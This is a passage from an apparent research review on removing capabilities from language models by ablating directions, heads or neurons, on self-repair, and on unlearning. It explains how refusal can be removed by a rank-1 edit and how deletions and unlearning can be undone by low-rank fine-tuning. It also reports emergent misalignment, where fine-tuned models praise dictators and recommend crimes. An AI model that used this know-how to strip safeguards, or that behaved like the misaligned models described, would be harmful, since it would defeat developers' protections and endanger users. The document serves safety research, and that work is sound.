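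How much a lower rank hurt performance depended more on difficulty than on subject. On synthetic tasks, such as checking whether brackets balance, the hardest items failed first. The loss also depended on the model. At the lowest rank tested, about 6% of full rank, Qwen2.5-0.5B fell from 99% to 71% at comparing the lengths of two strings, while Llama-3.2-1B still scored 96%.

The researchers lowered the rank of single feed-forward matrices in Qwen2.5-0.5B to suppress one subject and spare others. They tested the model on biology, chemistry, computer science, mathematics and physics. Most changes had little effect, but a few hurt particular subjects. They then ran a search that combined up to nine of these changes, rewarding low scores on the target subjects and heavily penalizing any loss of more than one point elsewhere. The search found settings that suppressed chemistry alone, or chemistry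 and biology together, with little harm to the other subjects.

Rauba and colleagues add that many different arrangements could suppress the chosen subject, which is evidence against chemistry having a single location. They also warn against assuming that any given rank matches a specific capability. The penalty in the search partly guarantees selectivity on the questions used in that search, so new questions would be a stronger test.

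They refit a probe in one experiment, on balanced brackets in Pythia-1B. They told the model to write a poem about the moon instead of answering, and trained a new probe at each rank to read the answer from the last layer. At ranks of 512 and above, the model's own answers fell to near chance, but the probe still read the right answer almost as well as the model normally gave it. At ranks of 64 and below, the probe fell to near chance too. The information had disappeared from that layer, but only after the matrices had lost about 97% of their rank, so the deletion was far from selective.

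### Attention heads and neurons

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, removed attention heads instead. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 of them. Finding the five most important by removing heads one at a time, and repeating the search after each choice, takes 5,120 tests. They needed about 100. In each test they silenced a small random set of heads and measured accuracy. They then used regression to estimate each head's effect, assuming that the effects add up and that most are zero.

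Silencing the top five heads for mathematics in Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy by 40.6 points on GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, and by 60.2 points on plain arithmetic. The average of four general benchmarks fell by 1.0 point. Silencing five random heads lowered GSM8K by 6.0 points and hardly affected arithmetic. Two heads caused most of the GSM8K loss. Earlier research found that one attends to the first operand of a sum and the other to the second. Silencing them therefore probably keeps the operands from reaching the place where the model adds them, much as deleting an operand's helix does.

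Silencing five heads can also affect more than five directions, because each head in this model can write along up to 128. But silencing a head removes only its own contribution to those directions.

The researchers repeated the procedure for code, swearing and rhyming, and in six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Scores on the targeted capability fell by 6.9 to 80.0 points, while the average score on general benchmarks never fell by more than 3.7. But they had first filtered out what they call universal heads. Silencing one of these in Llama-3.1-8B lowered mathematics scores by 81.3 points, code by 63.4 and the general benchmarks by 37.9. The filter makes sense in a search for specialized heads, but it makes the side effects look smaller than they would in an unfiltered search.

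Hazardous knowledge did not fit the pattern. In Llama-3.1-8B, silencing the top five heads lowered scores on questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity by only 0.5, 3.2 and 2.6 points. In the two smaller Llama models, silencing a single head brought these scores close to guessing, but it did the same to scores on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, and had little effect on other benchmarks. The head seems to help the models answer multiple-choice knowledge questions on any subject. Someone who tested only the hazardous questions would have concluded that the models had lost their hazardous knowledge.

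Bair and colleagues conclude that larger models localize capabilities more strongly, but for mathematics this depends on how the loss is measured. The Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters lost 22.8, 40.8 and 40.6 points. The smallest model had less to lose, because it originally scored only 32.9%. As a share of the original score, the losses fell with model size, from 69% to 62% to 52%.

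Han and colleagues ran the broadest survey, covering 46 tasks and models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. They grouped the tasks into language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, based on four networks in the human brain. Disrupting the top 0.1% of neurons for one task lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9 points on other tasks in the same group and 2.5 points on tasks in other groups.

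Formal reasoning dominates the first figure because it includes 20 of the 46 tasks and so accounts for 380 of the 580 ordered pairs within groups. The loss was 32.0 points for formal reasoning, 20.4 for language, 16.0 for physical reasoning and 7.9 for social reasoning, which is a real loss but far from a collapse. Giving the four groups equal weight lowers the average to 19.1.

In their main experiment, Han and colleagues replaced the neurons' activity with activity from an altered version of the question that has a different answer. They report similar results when they instead set the activity to zero or to its average.

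*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) covers six models that send each token through only some of their feed-forward blocks. Zeroing the 10% of neurons ranked highest for Chinese multiple-choice questions lowered scores on two Chinese exams to between 24% and 47%. Zeroing the same number of low-importance neurons did little harm, but this is a weak comparison because the method selects those neurons as the ones the model needs least.

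### The cases side by side

The comparison should also include failed deletions. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports one in a small transformer with 64 entries per activation. Deleting the directions that probes used to read the nesting structure had a negligible effect on behavior, while deleting the same number of random directions did much more damage. The probes' directions still had a use, since removing them only from the vectors that attention heads use to choose their targets sharply reduced attention to the bracket that the model had to close next.

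The table compares these results with those of the earlier sections. Losses are in points of accuracy unless the cell gives another measure, and a dash means there is no result.

| Capability and study | Model | Removed | Loss | Damage elsewhere | Random control | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text in images, Steinberg and Gal | Qwen3-VL-4B | 5 directions at each of 3 layers | 56.2 | At most 2.0 | None | None |
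| Refusal, Arditi and colleagues | 13 chat models | 1 direction, every layer | Models mostly complied | Little | — | — |
| Parity, Jiang | Pythia-160M | 140 of 768 directions on average | Relative drop of 0.71 | — | Relative drop of 0.02 | 53.8%, chance is 50% |
| Addition modulo 113, Riemenschneider and Frank | One-layer transformer | 8 of 128 directions | Nearly total | — | Almost no loss | — |
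| Judging arguments, Kean and Boix-Adsera | Qwen3-8B, Gemma-4-12B | 2 directions, 1 direction | About 48, to chance | Little, except multi-step deduction | None | None |
| Language identity, Punglia and colleagues | 4 models, 7–9 billion parameters | Up to 100 directions | Still readable | — | — | Over 99% |
| School mathematics, Dawes and colleagues | 14-billion-parameter reasoning model | Probe subspace | 5.5% of solved problems | — | 2.7% of solved problems | — |
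| Bracket structure, *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* | Small transformer | Probe subspace | Negligible | — | Larger loss | — |
| 24 language tasks, Fu and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Nothing; added rank-2 edits | From −2.5 (a gain) to 100, median 18 | Median perplexity up 0.5 | None | None |
| Chemistry and biology, Rauba and colleagues | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Part of the rank of several matrices | Lower scores | Little | — | — |
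| Balanced brackets, Rauba and colleagues | Pythia-1B | About 97% of the rank | Large | — | — | Near chance |
| School mathematics, Bair and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 5 heads | 40.6 | 1.0 | 6.0 | — |
| Code, swearing and rhyming, Bair and colleagues | 6 models | 5 heads | 6.9 to 80.0 | At most 3.7 | — | — |
| Hazardous knowledge, Bair and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 5 heads | 0.5 to 3.2 | About 1 | — | — |
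| 46 tasks, Han and colleagues | 6 models | 0.1% of neurons | 25.9 within a group | 2.5 | — | — |
| Chinese exams, *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* | 6 models | 10% of neurons | Scores fell to 24–47% | — | Small loss, unimportant neurons | — |

No row combines control tasks that were unharmed, a random deletion that did no damage, and a refitted probe that scored at chance. In the two rows where a refitted probe scored close to chance, the researchers had removed a large share of the space or of the weights' rank.

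The table can't give a percentage of capabilities that collapse, because its rows differ in what the researchers removed and how they measured the loss. There is also no natural way to count capabilities. Arithmetic is one row here but nine tasks in the survey by Han and colleagues, and counting a separable capability as several would raise the percentage.

Fu and colleagues' list gives a rough count for one small model and one kind of edit. The model started above 50% on 18 of the 24 tasks. On eight of these it ended at 52% or lower, and four of the eight edits had little effect on perplexity or the average score. Even four is a high estimate, because two of them, mathematics and moral reasoning, fell so far below 50% that the edits may have reversed the answers. A third, emotional understanding, started at only 61%.

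No such list exists for deleted directions. Deleting directions has made refusal and the ability to judge arguments collapse in ordinary language models, but the evidence doesn't show how common such collapses are.

### Which results get published

Journals and researchers tend to prefer positive results, which can make collapse look much more common than it is. Suppose that 10 of 100 capabilities collapse when someone deletes a few directions. If researchers publish all 10 collapses but only 10 of the 90 failures, half of the published cases will be collapses, although the true rate is one in ten. Nobody knows the real publication rates, so we can't correct for this bias.

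Selection also happens within studies. Steinberg and Gal chose the deletion they highlight after seeing how the alternatives performed, and Kean and Boix-Adsera searched at 15 depths in each model. Bair and colleagues chose the search settings that found the heads causing the largest loss on a sample of the target task, although they then measured the loss on the full benchmark. Han and colleagues kept only tasks on which a model answered both versions of at least 60% of the questions. These choices are reasonable for finding an effect, but they make the results unrepresentative of what a typical deletion would do to a typical capability.

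Failures are also hard to count because swapping a signal can change an answer that deleting the signal leaves intact, as in the earlier network that stores a value twice. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) proves that neither effect limits the size of the other. A swap's effect depends on how much the signal differs between two inputs, while a deletion's effect depends on how strong the signal is in one of them. A survey based on swaps could therefore count many more directions as important than one based on deletions, even in the same network.

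The evidence is also biased toward small models. Fu and colleagues ran their full list on a model with 1 billion parameters, and Rauba and colleagues used models of about that size or smaller. Jiang's language models have under 200 million. The work on refusal includes models with up to 72 billion, but most other experiments that delete directions use models with 14 billion or fewer. Findings in small models may not hold in larger ones. For example, Bair and colleagues found multiple-choice heads in the two smaller Llama models but not in the one with 8 billion parameters.

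Apparently no study has deleted directions for a list of capabilities fixed in advance and reported every result. Kean and Boix-Adsera propose a similar "cartography" as future work, which would use their search on many tasks to see which ones share directions. Han and colleagues' 46 tasks would be a good place to start, because each consists of pairs of nearly identical questions with different answers, the kind of contrast researchers need to compute directions. Researchers could then apply the same checks to the same models on every task, including a random subspace and a refitted probe.

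## What makes a capability separable?

No survey shows which capabilities collapse when researchers delete a few directions, but one can work out which ones should. Cut a network at one layer and write everything after the cut as a function g, which turns the activations h into the output g(h). Then split h into s, the part inside the deleted subspace, and r, the rest. The intact model computes g(s + r). The edited model computes

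g(s̄ + r)

where s̄ is the average of s, the same for every input. (With plain projection, s̄ is zero.)

If two inputs have the same r but need different answers, the edited model gets at least one of them wrong. If r determines the answer, the information remains, but the model may still fail because g computes the answer only from s.

The deletion changes neither g nor the earlier layers, so if the capability collapses, that shows only that the answers depend on s at that depth. Deletion finds bottlenecks in a computation, but most of the computation may happen before or after them.

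### Input routes, switches and answers

The deleted part can carry a piece of the problem, a signal that controls whether or how the model uses an ability, or a finished result. The edited model should keep different abilities in each case.

| What s carries | Cases | What should still work |
|---|---|---|
| Input route | Text in images, the numbers to be added | The same skill when the input arrives another way, such as typed text |
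| Switch | Refusal, the language of the answer | The skill itself, once something else triggers it |
| Verdict or answer | Validity of an argument, a finished sum, parity near the output | The steps that lead to the result |

Some cases don't fit the table neatly. Deleting a direction at layer 2 of InternVL blocked much more than text, so that direction seems to carry visual information in general. The single direction that Kean and Boix-Adsera deleted from Gemma may carry information from which the model still has to compute a verdict.

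Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, found another verdict that depends partly on very few neurons. They asked four chat models from different developers whether simple statements were true. One neuron in Llama, and two in each of the other models, carried 53% to 57% of the verdict. They measured this by setting those neurons to their values on a matching statement with the opposite truth value and recording how far the right answer's lead fell. On average the right answer still led. Deleting the signal would move the neurons only half as far, so if the response is roughly linear, it would remove about a quarter of the lead and change few answers.

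By the same argument, some capabilities should be hard to separate. These include broad knowledge, because questions about different facts name different things and have different answers. If 1,000 questions have 1,000 different one-word answers, the choice among those words can depend on up to 999 differences between output vectors, so a few directions are unlikely to hold all the answers. The names in the questions probably span about as many directions. A model could still have a switch for a whole subject, much as it has one for refusal, but ordinary training gives it no obvious reason to develop one.

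Long written reasoning should be hard to delete for a different reason. A model that writes out its steps adds each intermediate result to its own input as text, where later steps can use it. A deletion would stop the reasoning only if it blocked something that every step depends on.

The few relevant results fit these predictions. Silencing five attention heads barely affected hazardous knowledge in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and deleting probe directions from a reasoning model only slightly reduced the number of mathematics problems it answered correctly. But neither experiment included a search for the directions whose removal would do the most damage. A test of knowledge would also have to use open-ended questions, since a multiple-choice format creates a bottleneck of its own.

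### Four conditions

A capability should be easy to delete on its own if four things are true:

1. At some layer, the task passes through a variable that occupies few dimensions.
2. The model has no second copy of that variable.
3. Other tasks do not use the same directions.
4. Later layers read the variable linearly.

The first two determine whether the capability collapses, and the third determines whether anything else collapses with it. The fourth is unnecessary, although it seems as natural as the others.

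### How many dimensions a variable needs

Some variables need more than one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) calls a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that either vary independently or never occur together. Latitude and longitude could form a reducible feature, because each can vary without the other. The day of the week is close to irreducible, because models arrange the seven days in a circle and neither coordinate of the circle is meaningful on its own.

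Engels and colleagues asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day is two days from Monday. They moved the starting day's activation to another day's place on the circle that represents days, and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. The circle alone can therefore supply the starting day, which makes it an input route. GPT-2 also has circles for days and months, but it answered only 8 of 49 questions about days and 10 of 144 about months.

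Deleting one direction from a circle removes only some of the information about the day. If the first of the seven days is at angle 0, the horizontal coordinates of the days are 1, 0.62, −0.22, −0.90, −0.90, −0.22 and 0.62. Deleting the vertical direction leaves the first day distinct and merges the other six into three pairs. A later layer that used these values as well as possible could still pick the right day four times out of seven. Deleting both directions merges all seven days. A study that deleted only one direction per concept might wrongly conclude that information about the day could not be removed.

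Models' outputs, taken together, also have fewer dimensions than one might expect. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) built large tables of these outputs in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*. Each row is the beginning of a text, and each column is a continuation followed by one possible next token. Each cell holds the model's score for that token, given the beginning and the continuation. If a table has rank r, every row is a weighted sum of the same r patterns.

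When the continuation is empty, the output layer limits the table's rank because it computes all the scores from one activation. It sets no such limit for longer continuations, yet the tables of every trained model were close to tables of much lower rank. In OLMo-7b, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the strength of the ith strongest pattern fell roughly as i to the power −0.536. When strength falls faster than i to the power −0.5, a fixed number of patterns approximates the table equally well however large it grows. Strength fell more slowly in an untrained model of the same family, with an exponent of about −0.374, so training creates the structure.

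This result only weakly supports the idea that capabilities are separable. If the power law held exactly, the 500 strongest patterns would account for about three quarters of the squared size of a table with 10,000 rows, so "low" rank still means hundreds of dimensions. Those dimensions also cover every kind of text, and the result doesn't show that a few of them handle arithmetic and a few others handle logic.

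Low rank does not make a computation simple either. Golowich and colleagues prove that a table has rank at most d exactly when a certain simple model can produce it. The model keeps d numbers in memory and, at each new token, multiplies them by that token's matrix. One number is enough to track parity. It starts at 1, is multiplied by −1 at each 1 in the sequence, and stays the same at each 0. Deleting that number would destroy the ability, even though the rule that computes parity is in the matrices.

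### Spare copies and self-repair

A deletion can fail because a second copy survives, as in the earlier network that stores a value twice. Research on self-repair suggests that models often have some protection of this kind. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one that asks which sport an athlete plays. When the researchers replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts, later layers changed their own contributions. In the middle of the model, these changes made up for about 70% of the drop in the score of the model's top answer.

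Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect when they removed single attention heads from several families of models running on ordinary text. The repair was incomplete and varied so much between prompts that it sometimes overshot the original score.

Some components have little noticeable effect until others are removed. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) returned to the task in which GPT-2 completes a sentence with the right one of two names. Three heads are mainly responsible for writing that name. Silencing them lowered the right name's lead only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads compensated. Silencing the backups as well lowered the lead by 1.9 times the sum of the heads' separate effects. Gong and colleagues also prove that measuring single components in the intact model may not distinguish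 a dormant backup from a useless component. They therefore measure each head's effect before and after removing the main heads, and look for heads whose effect has grown.

Ahmad and colleagues doubt that backups switch on. In their account, some neurons always oppose the verdict, in proportion to the strength of the signal behind it. Weakening the signal also weakens their opposition, which looks like repair. Of the 81 neurons and similar directions that the main verdict neurons could influence, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the signal, and 52 of those opposed the verdict in this way.

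The distinction matters for deletion because a pure counterweight contains no spare copy. Suppose a signal adds 5 to the right answer's lead and a counterweight subtracts 2, so the lead is 3. If the signal is deleted, the counterweight stops subtracting and the lead falls to 0. The signal supplied 5 but the lead fell by only 3, so 40% of the damage appears to have been repaired, even though the model no longer prefers the right answer. Thus 70% repair doesn't mean that 70% of an ability survives. In GPT-2, however, most of the lead remained after the three main heads were deleted, so other heads must have supplied the right name.

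Steinberg and Gal's results don't clearly show that larger models have more spare copies of a capability. They suggest this to explain why deleting five directions at one layer left more reading ability in the wider of two Qwen models. For three deletions that span several layers, however, they list 71.3, 74.4 and 61.8 for the wider model without stating whether these are losses or remaining accuracy. The figures are probably losses, because if a similar list for Phi-4 showed remaining accuracy, editing a late control layer would have nearly abolished reading. The narrower model lost 76.3, 56.2 and 64.9 points under the same deletions, so neither model was consistently more resistant.

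Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, found that larger models repaired less of the damage from silencing heads. They tested six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, again on the task with two names, and compared them at equal damage. When the silenced heads had contributed 0.5 to the right name's lead, the smallest model made up for all of it, while the largest still lost about 0.38. This is partly because the smallest model had stronger counterweights that could ease off, which normally subtracted 1.1 from the lead, compared with 0.2 in the largest model. This is one narrow task, but the result gives no reason to assume that a larger model will be harder to damage.

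All these studies of self-repair remove or alter components, but deleting a direction can be harsher. A backup head that raises the score of "Mary" has to write along much the same direction as the head it replaces. Deleting that direction at every layer therefore blocks both heads, but if it is deleted at only one layer, later backups can still write along it. This makes backups a greater obstacle to deletion at one layer than at every layer, unless the second copy uses a different direction.

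### Directions that tasks share

*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) applies the concept of causal separability to languages. Two concepts are causally separable if changing one does not affect the distribution of the other. With a suitable way of measuring angles, such concepts correspond to nearly perpendicular directions.

The angle between two features' directions determines how much of one feature is lost when a researcher deletes the other. If a feature adds a vector of length 1 whose cosine similarity with the deleted direction is c, the remaining vector has length √(1 − c²). At c = 0.1 it keeps 99.5% of its length, at 0.5 it keeps 87%, and at 0.9 it keeps only 44%. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) similarly concludes that, in a mathematical model, changing one feature distorts the output only a little when all the feature directions are almost perpendicular.

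Two tasks may use the same feature, so perpendicular features do not guarantee separable tasks. For example, reading text in images relies on many of the heads that copy typed text. Huangfu and colleagues also compared general models with versions tuned for reading, and found that tuning kept most of the important heads the same and mainly changed how much each one mattered. So even the tuned models seem to use general mechanisms for finding and copying information. Similarly, deleting the results of the addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama would probably harm performance on calendar questions as well as sums.

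One task can also depend on another's directions without the reverse being true. Transcribing a sign may need the directions used for copying, while copying a typed sentence needs nothing from the image. Researchers should therefore delete each task's directions and test the other task, instead of measuring only the angle between the two subspaces.

### Readable and removable are different properties

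Later layers don't need to read the variable linearly, although the fourth condition required it. For example, suppose a and b are independent, each equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability. The activation is h = (a, b), and the task is to output the product ab.

| Activation (a, b) | Right answer ab | After deleting a |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | (0, −1) |
| (1, −1) | −1 | (0, −1) |
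| (−1, 1) | −1 | (0, 1) |

A network can solve the task with a simple nonlinear step, since ab = |a + b| − 1. But as with the validity of arguments, no linear probe can recover the answer from h, because the activations for the two answers have the same average, (0, 0). For the same reason, LEACE would delete nothing if a researcher used it to erase the answer.

Deleting *a* still destroys the task. Only *b* remains, and each value of *b* occurs equally often with each answer, so no later computation, linear or not, can exceed 50% accuracy. In the two-copy network, by contrast, a linear probe can easily read the answer, but deleting one copy leaves the answer intact. Whether a probe can read a label therefore doesn't determine whether a deletion can remove the task.

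Linear readability still affects how easily researchers find the right directions. A probe trained to predict ab doesn't reveal the directions for a or b. A search that measures how directions affect the model's predictions, like the one Kean and Boix-Adsera used, could find both, because those predictions depend on the nonlinear layers that follow.

Parity is a product of many such signs, with a factor of −1 for each 1 in the sequence. In the small recurrent and Mamba networks that Jiang trained, probes decoded parity poorly from early layers and almost perfectly from the last. Deleting the direction that separates 0 from 1 in the early layers should still ruin parity, because it removes the information that distinguishes the digits. It would also ruin every other task on the same digits. Jiang leaves open how to erase a property that a network encodes nonlinearly. As in the product example,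 it may be possible to delete one of the property's ingredients, but this would also damage any other task that needs the same ingredient.

Experiments on the days of the week also show that later layers can use a low-dimensional variable nonlinearly. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved an activation in Llama-3.1-8B around the circle of days at layer 2. The output changed little near each day and quickly in between, as if the model had seven separate states. Moving the activation halfway toward a neighboring day barely changed the hour that the model predicted for a train, but moving it the same distance in a direction outside the circle shifted the prediction by one to two hours. Engels and colleagues, by contrast, had taken the circle to represent continuous time after seeing phrases such as "very late on Monday" shift the activation toward the next day.

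The representations of the days still lie near a plane, so a projection can delete them even though the later layers respond in steps. These steps make partial deletion misleading, because weakening a signal may have no effect until it crosses a boundary. If halving the signal has no effect, we can infer little about what deleting it fully would do.

### Are capabilities distributed?

Kean and Boix-Adsera distinguish three ways a model might organize its abilities. It could have specialized mechanisms, one resource shared by many abilities, or high-dimensional representations of which each task uses only the relevant parts. Either of the last two would make it hard to remove one ability without affecting others.

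Extending the product example shows why a distributed code resists deletion. Suppose the network stores h = (a, b, ab). If a researcher deletes a or b, the answer is still stored as ab. If the researcher deletes ab instead, a later nonlinear layer can recompute it from a and b. Removing the answer requires deleting both ab and one of the other two entries. A network that stores many combinations of its variables may therefore have no single small part whose deletion removes the answer, even though no entry is an exact copy of another.

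Evidence for this view includes the attention heads that reading shares with copying, the edits that damaged nearly every task in a small Llama model, and the multi-step deductions that failed both when Kean and Boix-Adsera deleted their logic subspace and when they kept only that subspace. The successful deletions don't refute it, because a widely distributed computation can still end in a single number. Both views predict collapse close to the output.

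The two explanations differ on what happens in earlier layers. To test them, researchers could find the smallest subspace at each layer whose deletion reduces the task to chance, and compare those sizes with the first layer where a probe can read the answer. If deleting a few directions destroys the task well before the answer is readable, but spares other tasks with the same inputs and answer format, the model has a specialized passage for the task. If the number of directions stays high until the answer appears, the capability is distributed and only its result is confined to a few directions. Kean and Boix-Adsera instead measured how many directions are enough to keep the task, which can be a different number. In the network with three entries, keeping one is enough to preserve the task, but removing the task requires deleting two.

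A second experiment would look for spare copies of the capability by adapting the method of Gong and colleagues to directions. After one deletion, researchers would search the edited model for directions whose removal now matters more than before. They should find few if the capability relies on a specialized passage, but if its code is distributed, repeating the deletion and search should turn up new directions for several rounds.

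Broad knowledge would be the hardest test of this section's argument. Researchers could search for a few directions whose removal makes a model fail chemistry questions, then test it with open-ended questions on chemistry topics left out of the search and with questions in the same format on biology and history. If the model failed only the chemistry questions, either it has a switch for the subject or knowledge is much more compact than the argument predicts. Adding worked chemistry examples to the prompt would help distinguish these explanations, because the examples might turn a switch back on but would not restore missing facts that they do not contain.

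## Can a dangerous capability be removed this way, and does it stay removed?

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can delete directions each time the model processes a request, and users who only send text cannot switch the deletion off. Once the developer publishes the weights, others can run the model without the deletion, or retrain the model if the deletion is built into the weights.

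Broad hazardous knowledge probably doesn't depend on just a few directions, so even a developer with full control of the model may not be able to remove it by deleting a few. Deletion is more promising when the dangerous skill depends on a narrow input route, such as reading instructions in an image.

A deletion on the developer's servers can also fail even if nobody changes the weights. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning (the removal of selected knowledge from a trained model), warns that methods that act only while the model runs may suppress an answer but leave the underlying representation intact. A different kind of input might still reach that representation. In Gemma, for example, pictures of sums might do so after someone deletes the subspace for written sums. The developer can watch for such failures and change the deletion, or limit what each user can reach, as in the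 least-privilege networks of Rauba and colleagues, but it can do none of this once the weights are public.

### Writing the deletion into the weights

The developer of an open-weight model can't force others to run extra code, so the deletion has to go into the weights. Let W be a matrix that writes to the residual stream. It turns a layer's internal values x into a vector Wx, which the layer adds to the stream. Replacing W with

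W' = (I − UUᵀ)W

makes the layer add (I − UUᵀ)Wx instead, which has no part inside the deleted subspace. If the developer edits everything that writes to the stream in this way, including the tokens' starting vectors, nothing enters the subspace. A deletion at a single layer has no exact counterpart of this kind, because editing the earlier matrices would also change what the earlier layers read.

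The edit takes the following part away from each matrix:

W − W' = UUᵀW

Every column of this product is a combination of the k columns of U, so the lost part has rank at most k. Adding it back restores the original matrix exactly:

W = W' + U(UᵀW)

For example, let W have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 1), and let the deleted direction be u = (0.6, 0.8). Then uᵀW = (3, 2), and the deletion subtracts a matrix with the rows (1.8, 1.2) and (2.4, 1.6), leaving (−0.8, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.6). Adding back the product of u and (3, 2) restores W. For one direction deleted from a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the repair takes 8,192 numbers, about 0.05% of the matrix's entries. LoRA, the fine-tuning method that Fu and colleagues used for their 24 edits, adds a low-rank product of this form, so it can represent the repair at rank k or higher.

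Even though a small repair exists, an outsider might need many training steps to find it. But there is reason to expect fine-tuning to find it quickly, because the later layers still respond to the deleted directions. The gradient that reaches W' therefore usually has a component along those directions, so W' can start writing along them again after the first update. Apparently nobody has measured how long the repair takes for the reading or logic directions.

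The same fragility applies to safeguards that depend on few directions, such as refusal, which a rank-1 edit to each writing matrix can remove.

### Knowledge that is hidden but not gone

Most unlearning methods retrain the weights instead of projecting them, but some also work by disturbing activations. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), from 2024, trains a model so that text on a forbidden topic pushes the activations at an intermediate layer toward a random vector. A second training goal keeps the activations for other text close to what they were. The later layers then receive noise whenever the topic comes up, but the weights may still contain the facts.

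Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, proposed a strict definition of removal. Let Y be the answer to a question and θ' the weights after unlearning. The information is gone if

I(θ'; Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it dated from 1949 instead, the weights after a true removal would not be predictably different.

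Nobody can compute this quantity for a real model, so Deeb and Roger tested it indirectly. They made a model unlearn five sets of 157 facts, retrained it on four of the sets, and tested it on the fifth. They chose facts that reveal little about one another, such as the years of unrelated events, so that the retraining could not teach the fifth set. Any recovery on the fifth set would mean that the model had kept those facts after unlearning.

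They tried RMU and two other methods on Llama 3 8B, with settings that reduced its accuracy on other tasks by at most 5%. On facts from pretraining, retraining brought the unlearned models to at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. This ratio slightly overstates the recovery because it doesn't subtract the 25% that guessing would give. On invented birthdays that the model had learned only through fine-tuning, the ratio was again high for RMU but stayed below 35% for the other two methods, so the test doesn't always produce a high ratio.

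The result also limits what we can conclude from a refitted probe. Deeb and Roger point out that probes do poorly on models treated with RMU, even though well-chosen prompts can still extract the knowledge. RMU disturbs the activations that probes read.

Their own test can also miss hidden knowledge. A method that hid each fact in a different part of the model might pass the test, because uncovering some facts would not help uncover the rest. The test also doesn't work for skills such as programming, which researchers can't easily split into independent parts.

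Later studies mostly support the view that unlearning tends to suppress knowledge, and some researchers now look for signs of suppression in a model's activations. In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) compared activations for questions that name a subject with activations for the same questions without the name. In ten models, the differences pointed in similar directions for Harry Potter, which the models had learned about, but in scattered directions for authors invented for a benchmark.

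They then applied five unlearning methods, including RMU, to three models. When the differences were more scattered afterwards, examples in the prompt tended to recover less of the knowledge. But the rank correlation was only about −0.5, which leaves roughly three quarters of the variation in ranks unexplained, and the relationship could reverse for other ways of recovering knowledge. The measure therefore can't replace actually trying to recover the knowledge.

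### Editing out a persona in advance

A developer might also edit a model before release to remove some of the directions that later harmful fine-tuning would use. The idea comes from work on emergent misalignment. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on insecure code could start to praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) argues that such training uses directions that already represent what kind of person is speaking.

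Nadaf found these directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful training. The model read the same response after a prompt that described its writer as reckless and again after one that described the writer as careful. The differences in activations gave four directions at each of three layers, which together span a subspace of at most 12 dimensions. Nadaf then applied W' = (I − UUᵀ)W to the six matrices that write to the residual stream at those layers.

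The edit failed. Nadaf added increasing doses of the main persona direction back to the activations, and misaligned answers began to grow more probable relative to aligned ones at the same dose as in the original model. On average, aligned answers stayed more probable in both models. Nadaf also recomputed the persona directions from the edited model, and about 97% of their squared length lay inside the subspace that the edit was meant to clear.

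The second result is more informative, because even a complete edit of the writing matrices would probably fail the dose test. Adding a direction straight to the stream supplies what the edit removed, and the later layers still respond to it. The directions return because the edit covered only three of the model's 48 layers, and the other 45 contain 90 matrices that could still write into the subspace, as Nadaf acknowledges. The experiment therefore shows that editing six matrices is not enough, but it doesn't show what editing all of them would do.

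The evidence is also thin in other ways. Nadaf measured only the probability the model assigned to fixed misaligned answers compared with aligned ones, on 75 prompts, and did not evaluate any answers the edited model wrote. Nadaf also did not fine-tune the edited model on harmful data, so we don't know whether the edit would have made such training less effective.

Deleting the persona directions from the activations throughout the harmful fine-tuning lowered the share of broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while deleting a random subspace of the same rank left it at 27.5%. But the model also stopped giving the bad advice in the one area the training covered, so the deletion may have blocked more than the spread of misalignment.

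This drawback may be avoidable. Nadaf reports that Drake and Eberstadt, in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), made a similar deletion during training. It cut misalignment from 4.75% to 1.6%, and the model still learned the narrow coding task. Drake and Eberstadt credit the approach to Helena Casademunt and colleagues, who in 2025 reduced misalignment about tenfold in one model even though they lifted the deletion after training. This could help a company that fine-tunes models for its customers, but it offers no protection once the weights are public, because an outsider can train without the deletion.

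### Leaving the knowledge out of training

If editing a finished model leaves most of the dangerous knowledge in place, a developer could instead try to keep the model from learning it by filtering the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. Their stronger filter dropped every document with at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in the final phase.

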